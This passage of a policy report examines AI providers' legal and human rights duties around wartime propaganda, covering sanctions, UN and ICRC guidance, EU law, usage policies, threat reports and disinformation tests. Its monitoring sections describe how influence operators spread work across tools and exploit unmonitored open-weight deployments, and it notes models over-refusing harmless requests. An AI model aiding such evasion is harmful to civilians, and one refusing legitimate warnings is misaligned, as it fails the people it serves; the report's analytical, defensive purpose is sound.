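Downloaded models are a larger gap in the sanctions. The Center for Geopolitical Expertise ran its tools on its own server, so there was no account for a provider to close. The European Commission describes the AI ban as covering hosted models and computing platforms, which suggests that publishing a model's parameters falls outside it. The phrase "access to models" could be read more broadly, but the Commission's examples don't support that reading. If an EU developer's engineers helped a Moscow firm install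 or adapt the model, that help could still be a banned service.

EU sanctions, including those on Crimea, bind only EU companies and nationals, people in the EU, and business done at least partly there. EU companies must also make their best efforts to stop foreign subsidiaries they control from undermining the Russia sanctions. A Chinese company that hosts a model in China for a Russian customer is not bound by these rules unless it has a connection to the EU.

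The EU can respond by adding the supplier to its sanctions list. It has already listed organisations that provide technical means rather than messages. In July 2025 it listed Russia's state broadcasting network, which, according to the EEAS's *Russian hybrid threats* (2025), plays a key role in replacing Ukrainian broadcasting. A year later it sanctioned technology companies accused of helping the Kremlin repress internet users, as Politis' *EU agrees 21st sanctions package against Russia* (2026) reports. A listing would cut a foreign AI company off from European customers and banks, which would be a serious threat only if the company does business in Europe.

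## What precautions do human rights standards and regulation expect?

Human rights standards cover what a company does before its product hurts anyone, and they apply whoever the customer is. Sanctions bar providers from serving listed parties, but most armies and militias are not listed. The best-known human rights standards are voluntary. The EU also has binding laws on AI and online platforms, although it did not write them with foreign wars in mind.

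### Causing, contributing and being directly linked

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) cover the duties of states, the responsibilities of companies and remedies for victims. They apply to companies of every size. In wartime, they also expect companies to respect IHL standards, even though IHL itself places almost no obligations on companies.

Ruggie (2016), who drafted the Principles, explains that a company can cause harm, contribute to it, or be linked to it without contributing, and that each situation carries a different responsibility.

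A company causes harm when its own conduct produces that harm. Suppose a public chatbot wrongly identifies a named teacher as a rebel fighter to everyone who asks. No user wanted the false answer, so the provider has caused at least the damage to her reputation. The provider should correct the fault, prevent it from recurring and make amends to her.

A company contributes to harm when it helps or encourages someone else to cause it, as the managers did when they kept the militia's flagged account open. The company should stop contributing and help remedy the damage. It should also use its leverage, meaning its power to change the other party's behaviour, to reduce any harm that continues.

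A company is directly linked to harm if a customer uses its product to cause harm and the company has not contributed to it. For example, a propagandist might pose as a film studio to deceive a provider that has good safeguards. Under Principle 13 of OHCHR's *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, the company should still "seek to prevent or mitigate" the harm. The company does not have to compensate the victims.

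The UN human rights office treats the line between contributing to a harm and being linked to it as a matter of degree. Under its guidance, where a company falls depends on how far it enabled or encouraged the harm, whether it knew or should have known about it, and how good its precautions were. A provider that learns its filters fail in Tigrinya, a language of Ethiopia and Eritrea, and does not fix them for a year may move from being linked to contributing, even if it does nothing new.

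The "should have known" standard is much easier to meet than the knowledge that criminal courts usually require, and the Principles do not require proof of a crime. They can therefore cover the careless release of an open-weight model, which complicity law mostly does not cover.

### Heightened due diligence in a conflict

Under the Principles, every company should look for human rights risks, act on them, check whether that worked and report the results. The UN Development Programme and the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights published a guide to a more thorough version of this process for conflicts. UNDP's *Heightened Human Rights Due Diligence* (2022) describes the guide as a roadmap for addressing a company's effects on the conflict as well as on people. Sancroft's *Life During Wartime* says this is needed because business activity in a conflict is never neutral, even if the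 company follows best practice.

Suppose a provider has a contract with a country's information ministry, and two million other people there use its chatbot. Relations between the government and a minority region are getting worse.

The provider would begin with a conflict analysis that identifies who might fight and over what, who has been attacked before, and who controls the radio stations. For a language model, the analysis should include the slurs and coded phrases that each side uses, because a filter cannot catch euphemisms it hasn't been set up to detect. The provider also needs reviewers who read the local languages. *Assessing and Mitigating Conflict-Related Online Risks* (Schwertheim, Scheuble and von Bredow, 2025) notes that Facebook added moderation in Amharic and Oromo only after ethnic violence in Ethiopia had escalated.

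Next, the provider would work out who its users are and how they could affect the conflict. The ministry is the most obvious risk, but an advertising agency that works for the ministry is also a risk, as is a reseller whose customers the provider has never seen. If a government refuses to explain how it uses a product, the Global Network Initiative's *Human rights due diligence (HRDD) of tech infrastructure services in conflict settings* (2026) advises companies to examine the customer's human rights record and ask whether they will have any meaningful way to prevent misuse. The Initiative is an alliance of technology companies, human rights groups, investors and academics.

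The provider should decide in advance what will trigger closer scrutiny. The UN Working Group's warning signs include weak state institutions, a record of serious abuses, a build-up of weapons, emergency laws and inflammatory speech against particular groups. A provider could add signs from its own service, such as a sudden rise in requests for fake evacuation notices. Reports from outside the company also count as warning signs, and the Global Network Initiative notes that specific ones are much easier to investigate. For example, a report that a ministry used the provider's voice tool for Tuesday's broadcast gives a safety team more to investigate than a complaint that the company is helping the war.

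If the provider finds a problem, it should use its leverage, for example by turning off voice cloning for the ministry, requiring a person to review large orders, or threatening to suspend the contract. Civil society experts told the Global Network Initiative that companies should reserve the right to end a contract if a government breaks its terms or international law. This right is easiest to negotiate before signing, while the ministry is still seeking the provider's agreement.

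A powerful customer can resist a provider's restrictions. The US government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, apparently in large part because the company had tried to limit by contract how the government used its models. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September 2026. If that ruling stands, American providers will have less leverage over their own government than the UN guidance assumes.

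The last step is a responsible exit. The UN guidance asks companies to plan their exit before they need to leave, consider whether leaving would do more harm than staying, and warn the people who depend on them. The provider in the example could drop the ministry and keep serving the two million other users, some of whom may be using the chatbot to find medical advice. Microsoft did something similar in 2025. It disabled some of an Israeli military unit's services, but did not leave Israel, after investigating allegations that the unit had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The internet company Cloudflare resisted calls to cut off Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine so that Russians could still get outside information.

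A provider that leaves should also keep any evidence of crimes, subject to privacy law. Schwertheim and colleagues recommend that regulators require platforms to do this, because automated removals in past wars destroyed possible evidence.

The developer of an open-weight model has to do the conflict analysis and language testing before release, and most of the later steps do not apply to it.

It is hard to tell how many technology companies follow the guidance. Digital Watch's *Day 0 Event #255 Update Required Fixing Tech Sectors Role in Conflict* (2025) records a panel whose moderator, Meredith Veit, described a survey of more than 100 technology companies working in Israel or the occupied Palestinian territories. About 4 per cent responded, compared with 26 per cent in a similar survey about Russia and Ukraine. Companies that did not respond may still have taken precautions, since their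 lawyers may have told them not to answer, but outsiders cannot check without a response.

### What the Red Cross asks of technology companies

Between 2021 and 2023, an advisory board of 18 experts and leaders, chaired by the ICRC's president, studied digital threats in war. The board made 25 recommendations to warring parties, states, technology companies and humanitarian organisations, according to the ICRC's *Protecting Civilians Against Digital Threats During Armed Conflict*.

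Under Recommendation 15, which de Kerviler reproduces in *Protection of civilians against digital threats*, companies that run digital platforms should do more to detect harmful information and to analyse its sources, its types and how it spreads, particularly in armed conflicts. They should also align their policies and practices, including content moderation, with IHL and human rights standards.

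The ICRC's *Digitalization of armed conflict brings new threats for civilians* treats any information likely to harm civilians as harmful, even if no rule forbids it. A platform that followed the recommendation would therefore have to look at dehumanising posts that fall well short of incitement.

The recommendation only partly fits a model provider. A provider can study the types of harmful text its users request and write a usage policy that follows IHL, for example by banning threats to kill prisoners while allowing surrender appeals. But it usually cannot study how the text is distributed.

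Droege, Gisel and colleagues explain that the board also wanted states to regulate companies that sell tools developed to harm civilians. That would cover a contractor that builds a system to terrorise a city, but not the developer of the general-purpose model the system uses.

Later Red Cross texts mention AI more often but do not give model developers detailed instructions on propaganda. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* (June 2026) encourages technology companies to assess how their products might be used in war, avoid contributing to IHL violations and reduce the risks to civilians. Its three main concerns about military AI are autonomous weapons, systems that help commanders make decisions, and cyber operations.

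ICRC and IFRC's *Building the Movement's strategic and operational preparedness* (2025), which sets out draft elements for a resolution, links generative AI to the scale and speed of harmful information. It mainly addresses Red Cross and Red Crescent organisations, and its proposal for technology companies is more dialogue.

In 2023 the UN human rights office published a taxonomy of the human rights risks of generative AI, and the UN's 2024 principles on information integrity include recommendations for AI developers as well as platforms. No UN text appears to set out heightened due diligence specifically for generative models, so developers still have to combine these documents with the guidance on conflict.

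### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act is the main binding law for model providers in the EU, including foreign companies that offer their models there. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* dates to 27 July 2026, amended the Act and postponed many duties for "high-risk" systems to 2027 and 2028. Those duties concern uses such as recruitment and border control, so the delay makes little difference to wartime propaganda.

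The Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the customer is an army or a private contractor. A propaganda generator built only for a defence ministry is therefore exempt. A public chatbot is still covered if some officers use it, because its provider also offers it to civilians. The exemption refers to AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots. The separate duties for the underlying general-purpose models have no equivalent exemption, so they still apply to a company that sells its model to an army as well as the public.

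Since February 2025 the Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system appreciably weakens people's ability to make an informed choice and leads them to a decision that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

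An automated account that poses as a neighbour and persuades a family to take a road under shellfire would fit this ban well. The ban applies less clearly if an officer asks a chatbot for one fake notice and prints it, because the officer, not the system, deceives the family. In its guidelines, the European Commission expects providers of general-purpose systems to take feasible and proportionate measures against foreseeable misuse of this kind. A provider that had taken such measures would have a good defence if someone still got past them.

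Article 50(2) sets a more concrete duty, requiring providers to mark generated audio, images, video and text in a form that software can detect. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), this duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems placed on the market from that date, and older systems had until 2 December to comply. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* adds that Commission guidelines and a voluntary code of practice are available to help companies comply.

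A mark of this kind might have warned the news outlets that ran the AI-generated video of the strike on Evin Prison, but not an Iranian who saw the video on a phone without software to read the mark. Propagandists can also remove some marks, paraphrase marked text or use a tool that does not add marks. The Act also requires people who use an AI system professionally to disclose deepfakes, but a military unit outside the EU is unlikely to obey.

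The most demanding rules cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model is in this category if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Its provider must test it, including with adversarial attacks; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model from theft. These duties apply even if the provider releases the weights openly. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus also expanded the enforcement role of the Commission's AI Office.

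A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how providers can meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. The code lists four systemic risks that signatories must always assess, including "harmful manipulation", which covers the strategic distortion of the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. This definition fits many wartime information operations. Signatories also commit to reporting within ten days if they find or reasonably suspect that their model led to someone's death.

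However, the Act defines systemic risk by its impact on the EU market, so the definition clearly covers a campaign to frighten voters in Poland but may not cover one to frighten villagers in Sudan. People outside the EU still benefit indirectly if the provider uses the same safeguards everywhere and those safeguards work in the local language.

### Rules for platforms and very large companies

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates services that carry other people's content. Articles 34 and 35 require platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks, including illegal content and threats to public security. Article 36 lets the Commission require them to take special measures in a crisis that seriously threatens public security or health in the EU.

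Schwertheim and colleagues want regulators to apply these powers to foreign conflicts, propaganda from which can reach refugees and minorities in Europe. They acknowledge that this is not the law's main aim. A war in Africa could cause enormous suffering without meeting the threshold in Article 36.

A company that only supplies a model is not a platform, so these duties do not apply to it. They can apply when a provider puts its model inside a large platform or search engine. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok to its service. If a militia used a different company's model to write posts for X, X would have to consider the resulting risks, but the Digital Services Act would impose no duties on the model's provider.

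The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive once looked like the best route to a general duty, because it turns parts of the UN Guiding Principles into law. The EU cut it back in early 2026. It will now apply from July 2029 to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and to foreign companies with more than €1.5 billion in turnover inside the EU. The EU also dropped the Directive's common rules on civil liability, so victims must rely on national law.

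The Directive may do little for war victims even if the largest AI providers comply with it. It mainly covers a company's own operations, subsidiaries and suppliers. It also covers some distribution of products, but not what customers do with them. A provider would have to examine the working conditions of the people who label its training data, but not how a militia uses the finished model.

None of these EU laws clearly requires the provider to close the flagged account. If the militia is outside Europe and broadcasts only on local radio, the Digital Services Act does not apply to the provider and the Directive does not cover the customer's conduct. The marking duty may not apply to a version of the chatbot offered only outside the EU, and listeners could not detect a mark anyway. The rules on systemic risk might require the provider to strengthen its model's safeguards.

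### Can a voluntary standard create liability?

The argument against liability starts from the Guiding Principles, which state that they create no new obligations in international law. Debevoise and Enodo's *Practical Definitions of Cause, Contribute, and Directly Linked* (2017) also describes them as non-binding. The Principles distinguish a company's responsibility to respect human rights from its legal liability, which depends mainly on national law. A judge who ordered a provider to pay damages simply for ignoring the UN guide on conflict would therefore be treating non-binding guidance as law.

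Courts can still use the standards in more limited ways. Negligence depends on what a reasonable company would have foreseen and done. Since the UN has warned companies for years that conflict increases the risk of abuse, a provider that sold a voice-cloning system to a ministry at war would struggle to argue that harm was unforeseeable. Such a warning can make harm foreseeable even if the provider never endorsed the guidance.

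The clearest example is a 2021 case in which a court in The Hague used the Guiding Principles to interpret the general duty of care in Dutch law, and ordered Shell to reduce its carbon emissions by 45 per cent by 2030. An appeal court overturned the order in 2024 but agreed that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions. A Dutch court could use the same method to decide what care an AI provider owes civilians in a war, though it would still be hard to prove that the provider's carelessness injured a particular person.

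A company's own promises can matter more than the UN's advice. Shany's *Big tech companies' obligations under international human rights law* discusses Meta's decision to make international human rights law part of its corporate policy. If a provider publishes a similar policy and ignores it, investors or customers could claim that it misled them. In the *Vedanta* case, the UK Supreme Court accepted that a parent company might owe a duty of care if it publicly claimed to supervise its subsidiaries, even if it did not do so. Claimants could make a similar argument against a provider that advertises constant monitoring for violent misuse, although the provider's customers are not its subsidiaries.

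A company that promises nothing gives claimants less to quote, so a cautious lawyer might prefer a vague policy to a detailed one. But a company with no procedures has little to show a court when something goes wrong. Under the commentary to the Guiding Principles, due diligence can help a company show that it took every reasonable step, but does not automatically protect it from liability.

The effect of the UN guidance will differ between countries. Dutch judges can start from an open-ended duty of care, but a claimant in the United States would have to establish a duty before the guidance could help show that the provider breached it.

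## How well do usage policies and monitoring work?

Every major AI provider publishes usage rules that forbid much wartime propaganda that the law allows. It is harder to tell how well the providers enforce them. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) describes a 2023 survey in which ten leading developers all disclosed which uses they prohibited, but only three disclosed how they enforced the prohibitions. Providers have since published much more about enforcement, mostly in reports on operations they caught.

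### What the policies ban

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November 2026. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy* by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. xAI's policy, now issued under the name SpaceXSI (2026), dates from August. Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025) is a year old, and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is almost two. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* covers an open-weight model released in April 2025. In mainland China, Moonshot AI's *Kimi Terms of Services* (2026) have applied to its chatbot's users since 12 November.

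| Provider | Influence operations | Incitement | Military use | Exceptions for governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bans deceit, impersonation and election interference | Bans threats, terrorism and violence | Bans weapons use; national security work needs approval | Case by case |
| Anthropic | Bans deceptive campaigns in detail | Bans promoting violence or intimidation | Bans weapons work and battlefield management, but not all military use | Tailored contracts |
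| Google | Bans deceptive impersonation and misleading claims about government | Bans inciting violence | No specific rule | Only a general exception for public benefit |
| Meta (Llama 4) | Bans disinformation and fake engagement | Bans inciting violence | Bans military and warfare uses | On request |
| SpaceXSI | Bans fake accounts and deceptive impersonation | Bans promoting critical harm to human life | Bans weapons of mass destruction, but not all military use | None stated |
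| Mistral AI | Bans deliberately misleading content | Bans inciting violence | Bans content related to warfare | Policy does not cover systems that customers run themselves |
| Moonshot AI | Bans deception and spreading rumours | Bans inciting genocide and war crimes | Bans any military-related purpose | None in its conduct rules |

Anthropic has the most detailed rules on influence operations. They cover hidden sponsorship, networks of fake news sites, and planting material where search engines and AI systems will pick it up. They also forbid selling such work as a service, so an agency that fills invented news sites with articles for a client breaks the rules whoever the client is. OpenAI relies more on broad bans on deceit and impersonation, which would cover most of the same conduct but make it less clear to users what is forbidden.

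Moonshot is the only one of the seven providers whose rules name genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. Those rules also ban content that damages China's national honour or interests, so a Uyghur activist who used its chatbot to document abuses could lose his account as easily as a propagandist could.

None of these policies follows humanitarian law closely. An officer who fakes a radio order from an enemy general is using a lawful ruse, but he is also impersonating a real person, which most of the policies forbid. If he animates a real prisoner's photograph, he has probably broken the Third Geneva Convention, but a provider would have to rely on a general rule such as OpenAI's ban on using people's likenesses without consent. The policies do not mention prisoners of war, evacuation notices or the red cross emblem, so a reviewer deciding whether to allow a leaflet would get little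 help from them.

### Exceptions and penalties

Militaries often get different terms from other users. Meta's licence bans military use, but its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* invites government agencies to ask about prohibited uses. TechRadar's *Meta will now work with government agencies to develop military applications* reports that the company offered Llama to US agencies and contractors for national security work in 2024.

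Mistral's usage policy bans warfare content on the company's own platform but does not apply to products running on a customer's or partner's infrastructure. Mistral can therefore sell to armed forces without contradicting this policy, and defence brings in 10 to 15 per cent of its revenue. AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used* (2026) lists active contracts with the French, Singaporean and Luxembourg armed forces. The one relevant restriction in Mistral's terms for customer-run systems covers its audio models, whose users must follow the usage policy and may not clone voices without consent or use them for disinformation.

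Anthropic can tailor its restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal authority if it judges the safeguards adequate. When it first announced such exceptions in *Expanding access to Claude for government* (2024), it said its ban on disinformation campaigns would remain. The current policy does not repeat that commitment. Readers cannot tell from the policy alone whether a defence ministry may use Claude for deception, because the terms would be in a contract the public cannot see.

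The usual penalty for a breach is losing access. Anthropic may warn users, slow or limit their access, or suspend or close their accounts. Under its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google notifies users first, may restrict those who repeatedly violate the policy, and allows appeals. Moonshot can close an account without notice. DeepSeek (2026), another Chinese provider, keeps records of suspected crimes and reports them to the authorities. These rules are part of a contract between the provider and the user, so someone the user harms can report a breach but usually cannot enforce the contract.

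Enforcement is weakest for downloaded models. Meta can end a user's licence and sue over continued use, but it first has to find out who the user is. A DeepSeek model licence that ConductAtlas quotes bans military use "in any way", but DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which does not restrict military use.

### How providers look for misuse

Suppose a propaganda office opens eight accounts on a hosted chatbot and uses them to run fake local newspapers. The provider could first notice the office at registration, by checking the users' location, payment details and, for larger customers, identity. OpenAI also requires businesses to get approval before reselling direct access to its models, which lets it ask who the final customers are.

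Once the accounts are active, classifiers score the requests and answers. A classifier is a model trained to recognise a category of content, such as threats of violence. It can block an answer immediately or flag the conversation for later. Classifiers work best when the text itself is harmful, and less well with an ordinary article about road repairs that the office publishes to make a fake newspaper look real.

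Account clustering can reveal an operation even if no single article breaks a rule. The provider looks for accounts that share technical or billing details, are active at the same hours or handle the same text. Eight ordinary customers, for example, would rarely all write for the same unknown newspaper.

Human investigators then read the flagged conversations and search for the resulting posts online. They sometimes also find the operators' internal paperwork. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a case in which users who ran fabricated American and Chinese immigrant personas asked ChatGPT to polish their work reports, which revealed how the operators thought about avoiding exposure. A court would find these work reports far more useful than the posts because they show what the operators were trying to do.

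Investigators cannot give most accounts this much attention. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, or nearly 8,000 a day (Anthropic, 2026). If a person spent ten minutes on each, the company would need about 165 reviewers working eight-hour days, so automated systems probably make most of these decisions. The total covers every type of violation, including use from unsupported regions, so it gives little indication of how many banned users were propagandists.

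Finally, providers pass leads to social media companies, to one another and sometimes to governments, and they publish some cases. A platform can then remove the fake newspapers' accounts.

### What the threat reports found

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024. These networks include scammers and hackers as well as propagandists. The company's June 2025 report covered ten operations. Four probably came from China, and others had links to Russia, Iran, the Philippines and Cambodia.

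Anthropic's *Operating Multi-Client Influence Networks Across Platforms* (2025) describes a commercial operation that ran more than 100 fake political personas for clients in several countries. The operators used Claude to write content and to decide when each persona should comment on, like or share a post. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of the content went viral. The influence operations in Anthropic's 2026 report had links to France, Iran, an Iranian exile group, Russia and the United Arab Emirates.

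These lists are a poor guide to which countries run the most operations. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in Russia, China or Iran, so any sign that a user is there is a reason to look more closely. A military contractor in a supported country, with a business account and a real credit card, attracts less suspicion. The Emirati case shows that a provider will sometimes expose a US partner, but one case is not enough to estimate how many others the provider missed.

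Outside tips matter a great deal. In August 2024 OpenAI used Microsoft's published research to find ChatGPT accounts belonging to Storm-2035, an Iranian operation that wrote about the war in Gaza and the American election. OpenAI closed the accounts and, ten months later, reported banning more from the same operation. University researchers uncovered the PRISONBREAK network, which sent people towards Evin Prison, by tracing its accounts on X. No AI provider appears to have said publicly that its model was used to make the Evin video.

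Most of the operations in these reports reached few real people, but the audience figures are incomplete. Investigators can count views on a public post but not listeners to a village radio station, and the reports cover only operations that were detected. Providers also have an interest in describing operations as failures, though their findings broadly match those of outside researchers.

The reports rarely show how long an account stayed open. A useful report would include the dates of the first violating request, the first warning inside the company and the account's closure. Without those dates, outsiders cannot tell whether a provider acted within a day of noticing or waited four months, a difference that could decide whether its managers were accomplices.

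Monitoring can be useful even when it does not stop an operation. OpenAI used the status reports of the Chinese user who targeted Sanae Takaichi to conclude that the wider effort was "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI could expose that effort but not end it, because much of it did not depend on ChatGPT.

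### Do models refuse to write war disinformation?

The independent tests are mostly small or old, and few concern war. *Disinformation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Vykopal et al., 2024) tested ten models by asking them to write news articles supporting 20 false narratives, some of them about Russia's war in Ukraine. Many produced convincing articles. ChatGPT was among the more cautious, and more often contradicted the narrative or added a warning. All ten models are now several generations out of date.

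*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams et al., 2025) reports a larger test, in which 13 models each received 2,200 malicious prompts about elections. Most models broadly complied. The few that often refused also refused harmless questions about elections, which suggests they were reacting to the subject rather than the deception.

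NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tests whether chatbots repeat false claims in the news. In August 2025 the ten chatbots it tested repeated them in 35 per cent of their answers, up from 18 per cent a year earlier. Some prompts imitated a propagandist and the rest imitated a curious or misinformed user, so the figure counts factual errors as well as compliance with requests for propaganda. In October 2025 NewsGuard asked OpenAI's video generator, Sora, to illustrate 20 false claims, and Sora produced convincing videos for 16. Five of the claims had originated in Russian disinformation operations. The sample was small, but 16 failures indicate that the safeguards were not reliable.

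No independent test appears to show how often the models of late 2026 would write a threat to prisoners or a fake evacuation notice in a language such as Tigrinya. Such a test would also need to include legitimate requests. Suppose aid workers and propagandists make 1,000 requests for evacuation notices, ten of them for fakes. A model that refuses 90 per cent of the fake requests and 5 per cent of the genuine ones will block nine fakes and about 50 real warnings. A test using only malicious prompts would miss the blocked warnings, and in a city under bombardment they might do more harm than blocking the fakes does good.

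Refusal rates do not account for requests that look innocent, such as one to translate a fake evacuation notice. To stop this type of disinformation, providers have to look at who is asking and what their accounts have been doing, which tests of single prompts cannot measure.

### What providers cannot see

The most obvious gap in monitoring is a model that runs outside its developer's systems. According to ConductAtlas, Meta does not receive prompts or answers when customers use its models through another company's hosting platform. The hosting company could monitor this use, but it may have weaker rules or no investigators who know about influence operations. If a ministry runs a model on its own servers, anyone outside the ministry may be unable to monitor it.

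Operators also divide work between models. OpenAI's October 2025 report describes a Russian operation, Stop News, that used ChatGPT to write prompts for videos it apparently made with other companies' tools. OpenAI could see the prompts but not the finished videos, while a video company would have seen odd requests with no explanation. The best available remedy is for companies to share leads, though they may be reluctant to tell competitors about their customers, and privacy law limits what they can pass on.

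Machine translation helps a provider catch plain threats in a language its staff cannot read, but it tends to lose the slurs and euphemisms that make a message dangerous. The provider can hire speakers of the language, but in an ethnic conflict a reviewer may have relatives on one side or be at risk if their name leaks.

More monitoring is not always better for civilians. Journalists, lawyers and opposition activists also use chatbots in wartime, and an investigator who can read a propagandist's prompts can read theirs. DeepSeek's duty to report suspected crimes is reassuring if the crime is incitement to massacre, but less so if it is criticism of the government. A reasonable compromise is for automated systems to scan widely, for people to read only what is flagged, and for providers to keep flagged material longer than the rest. Meta's terms for its hosted service roughly follow this pattern.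 According to ConductAtlas, Meta keeps content when its systems flag a possible violation, and also for safety and abuse reviews.

### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

A provider that sells to a state knows who its customer is but may have less power to monitor what the customer does. In May 2025 Microsoft said it had found no evidence that its cloud and AI services had been used to harm people in Gaza, but it acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers.

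On 6 August 2025, the Guardian reported in *'A million calls an hour'* that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers in Europe. Microsoft's terms already prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, and the company hired outside lawyers to investigate. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the story and had disabled specific storage and AI services used by a unit of the Israeli defence ministry.

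Microsoft relied on its own business records, such as accounts of how much storage the ministry was using and where, together with internal messages, and did not read the ministry's data. An AI provider could do something similar if a ministry suddenly ordered 40,000 minutes of cloned speech in a neighbouring country's language. The volume would justify asking what the speech was for, though it would not prove that the speech was unlawful.

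The withdrawal was slow, coming seven weeks after the newspaper report, and the unit had reportedly moved its data out of Microsoft's European servers in the meantime. Microsoft's earlier review had also missed what journalists later found. The case shows that a large company can cut off part of an army during a war, but that outsiders may have to discover the problem first.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

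In July 2025, four AI companies (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI) received Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic wanted advance assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, but the government refused. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* (2026) records that the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk to national security on 27 February 2026.

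Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the government had designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk (the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). On 13 October the company requested a rehearing (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

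Neither of Anthropic's two conditions concerned propaganda, so a win for Anthropic would not have stopped the Pentagon from using Claude in an information operation. But the majority's reasoning affects any restriction a provider enforces technically. If the power to change or switch off a model is a security risk, a defence ministry has a reason to insist on a copy the provider cannot monitor or update. The provider would then have to rely on the contract and the ministry's honesty.

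Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, thinks providers should not make these choices. He told AFP that a defence ministry has "considerably more legitimacy" to decide than a technology supplier, although he accepted that Mistral is responsible for choosing its customers. In its principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI also wants accountable democratic institutions to decide how governments use AI, but it prohibits certain uses, such as mass domestic surveillance.

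Mensch has a good point about military judgement, because a company in Paris is badly placed to judge which bridge an army should pretend to attack. His argument is much weaker for an unlawful operation, because an elected government has no more right than a militia to threaten prisoners with death. Choosing customers carefully also gives little protection if a respectable ministry changes its behaviour after the contract begins. A provider can leave lawful tactics to the army and still reserve the right to stop serving it if it threatens prisoners.

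### What a defensible programme would contain

Usage policies need written rules about war, with examples that reviewers can apply. A provider could ban threats to people who surrender, orders to take no prisoners, false evacuation and medical notices, and fabricated evidence that a named civilian is a fighter. It could expressly allow appeals to surrender, translation of propaganda for courts and historians, and genuine public warnings. Providers need to decide separately whether to allow lawful military deception. A provider might refuse such requests on a public chatbot, where it cannot tell a soldier from a fraudster, but allow them under a government contract that explicitly bans unlawful operations.

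The provider should also decide what changes when a conflict starts. It should give someone the authority to declare an escalation, based on warning signs that human rights due diligence should already have identified. The provider could then bring in reviewers who speak the relevant languages, tighten limits on cloning the voices of military and political leaders, and open a reporting channel for aid agencies and local journalists. The declaration should expire after a fixed period unless someone renews it, because otherwise civilians may still be using a worse product five years after a war.

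A contract can require the ministry to name the units that will use the model, keep its own logs and let an independent inspector examine those logs after a credible allegation. These terms are useful when the provider cannot see the prompts itself, though governments will want different ones. After releasing an open-weight model, the developer can still refuse technical support to a known abuser.

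Records have to last long enough for courts to use them. The International Court of Justice ruled on Myanmar nine years after the 2017 violence, but Anthropic's published retention rules in 2025 allowed it to keep flagged conversations for up to two years. When investigators connect an account to a possible international crime, the provider should preserve the prompts, the answers, the times, the model version and the account details, and restrict who can open them. It should also record who in the company learned what, and when.

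Every flagged account needs a named person who must decide what to do with it by a deadline. A provider might allow 24 hours if someone appears to be in immediate danger and seven days otherwise, with a quick appeal for legitimate users, such as a film studio writing a war film. Investigators can suspend risky features while they check. If the deadline passes without a decision, the system should suspend the account automatically, so that the company does not keep serving a militia because nobody reviewed the case.
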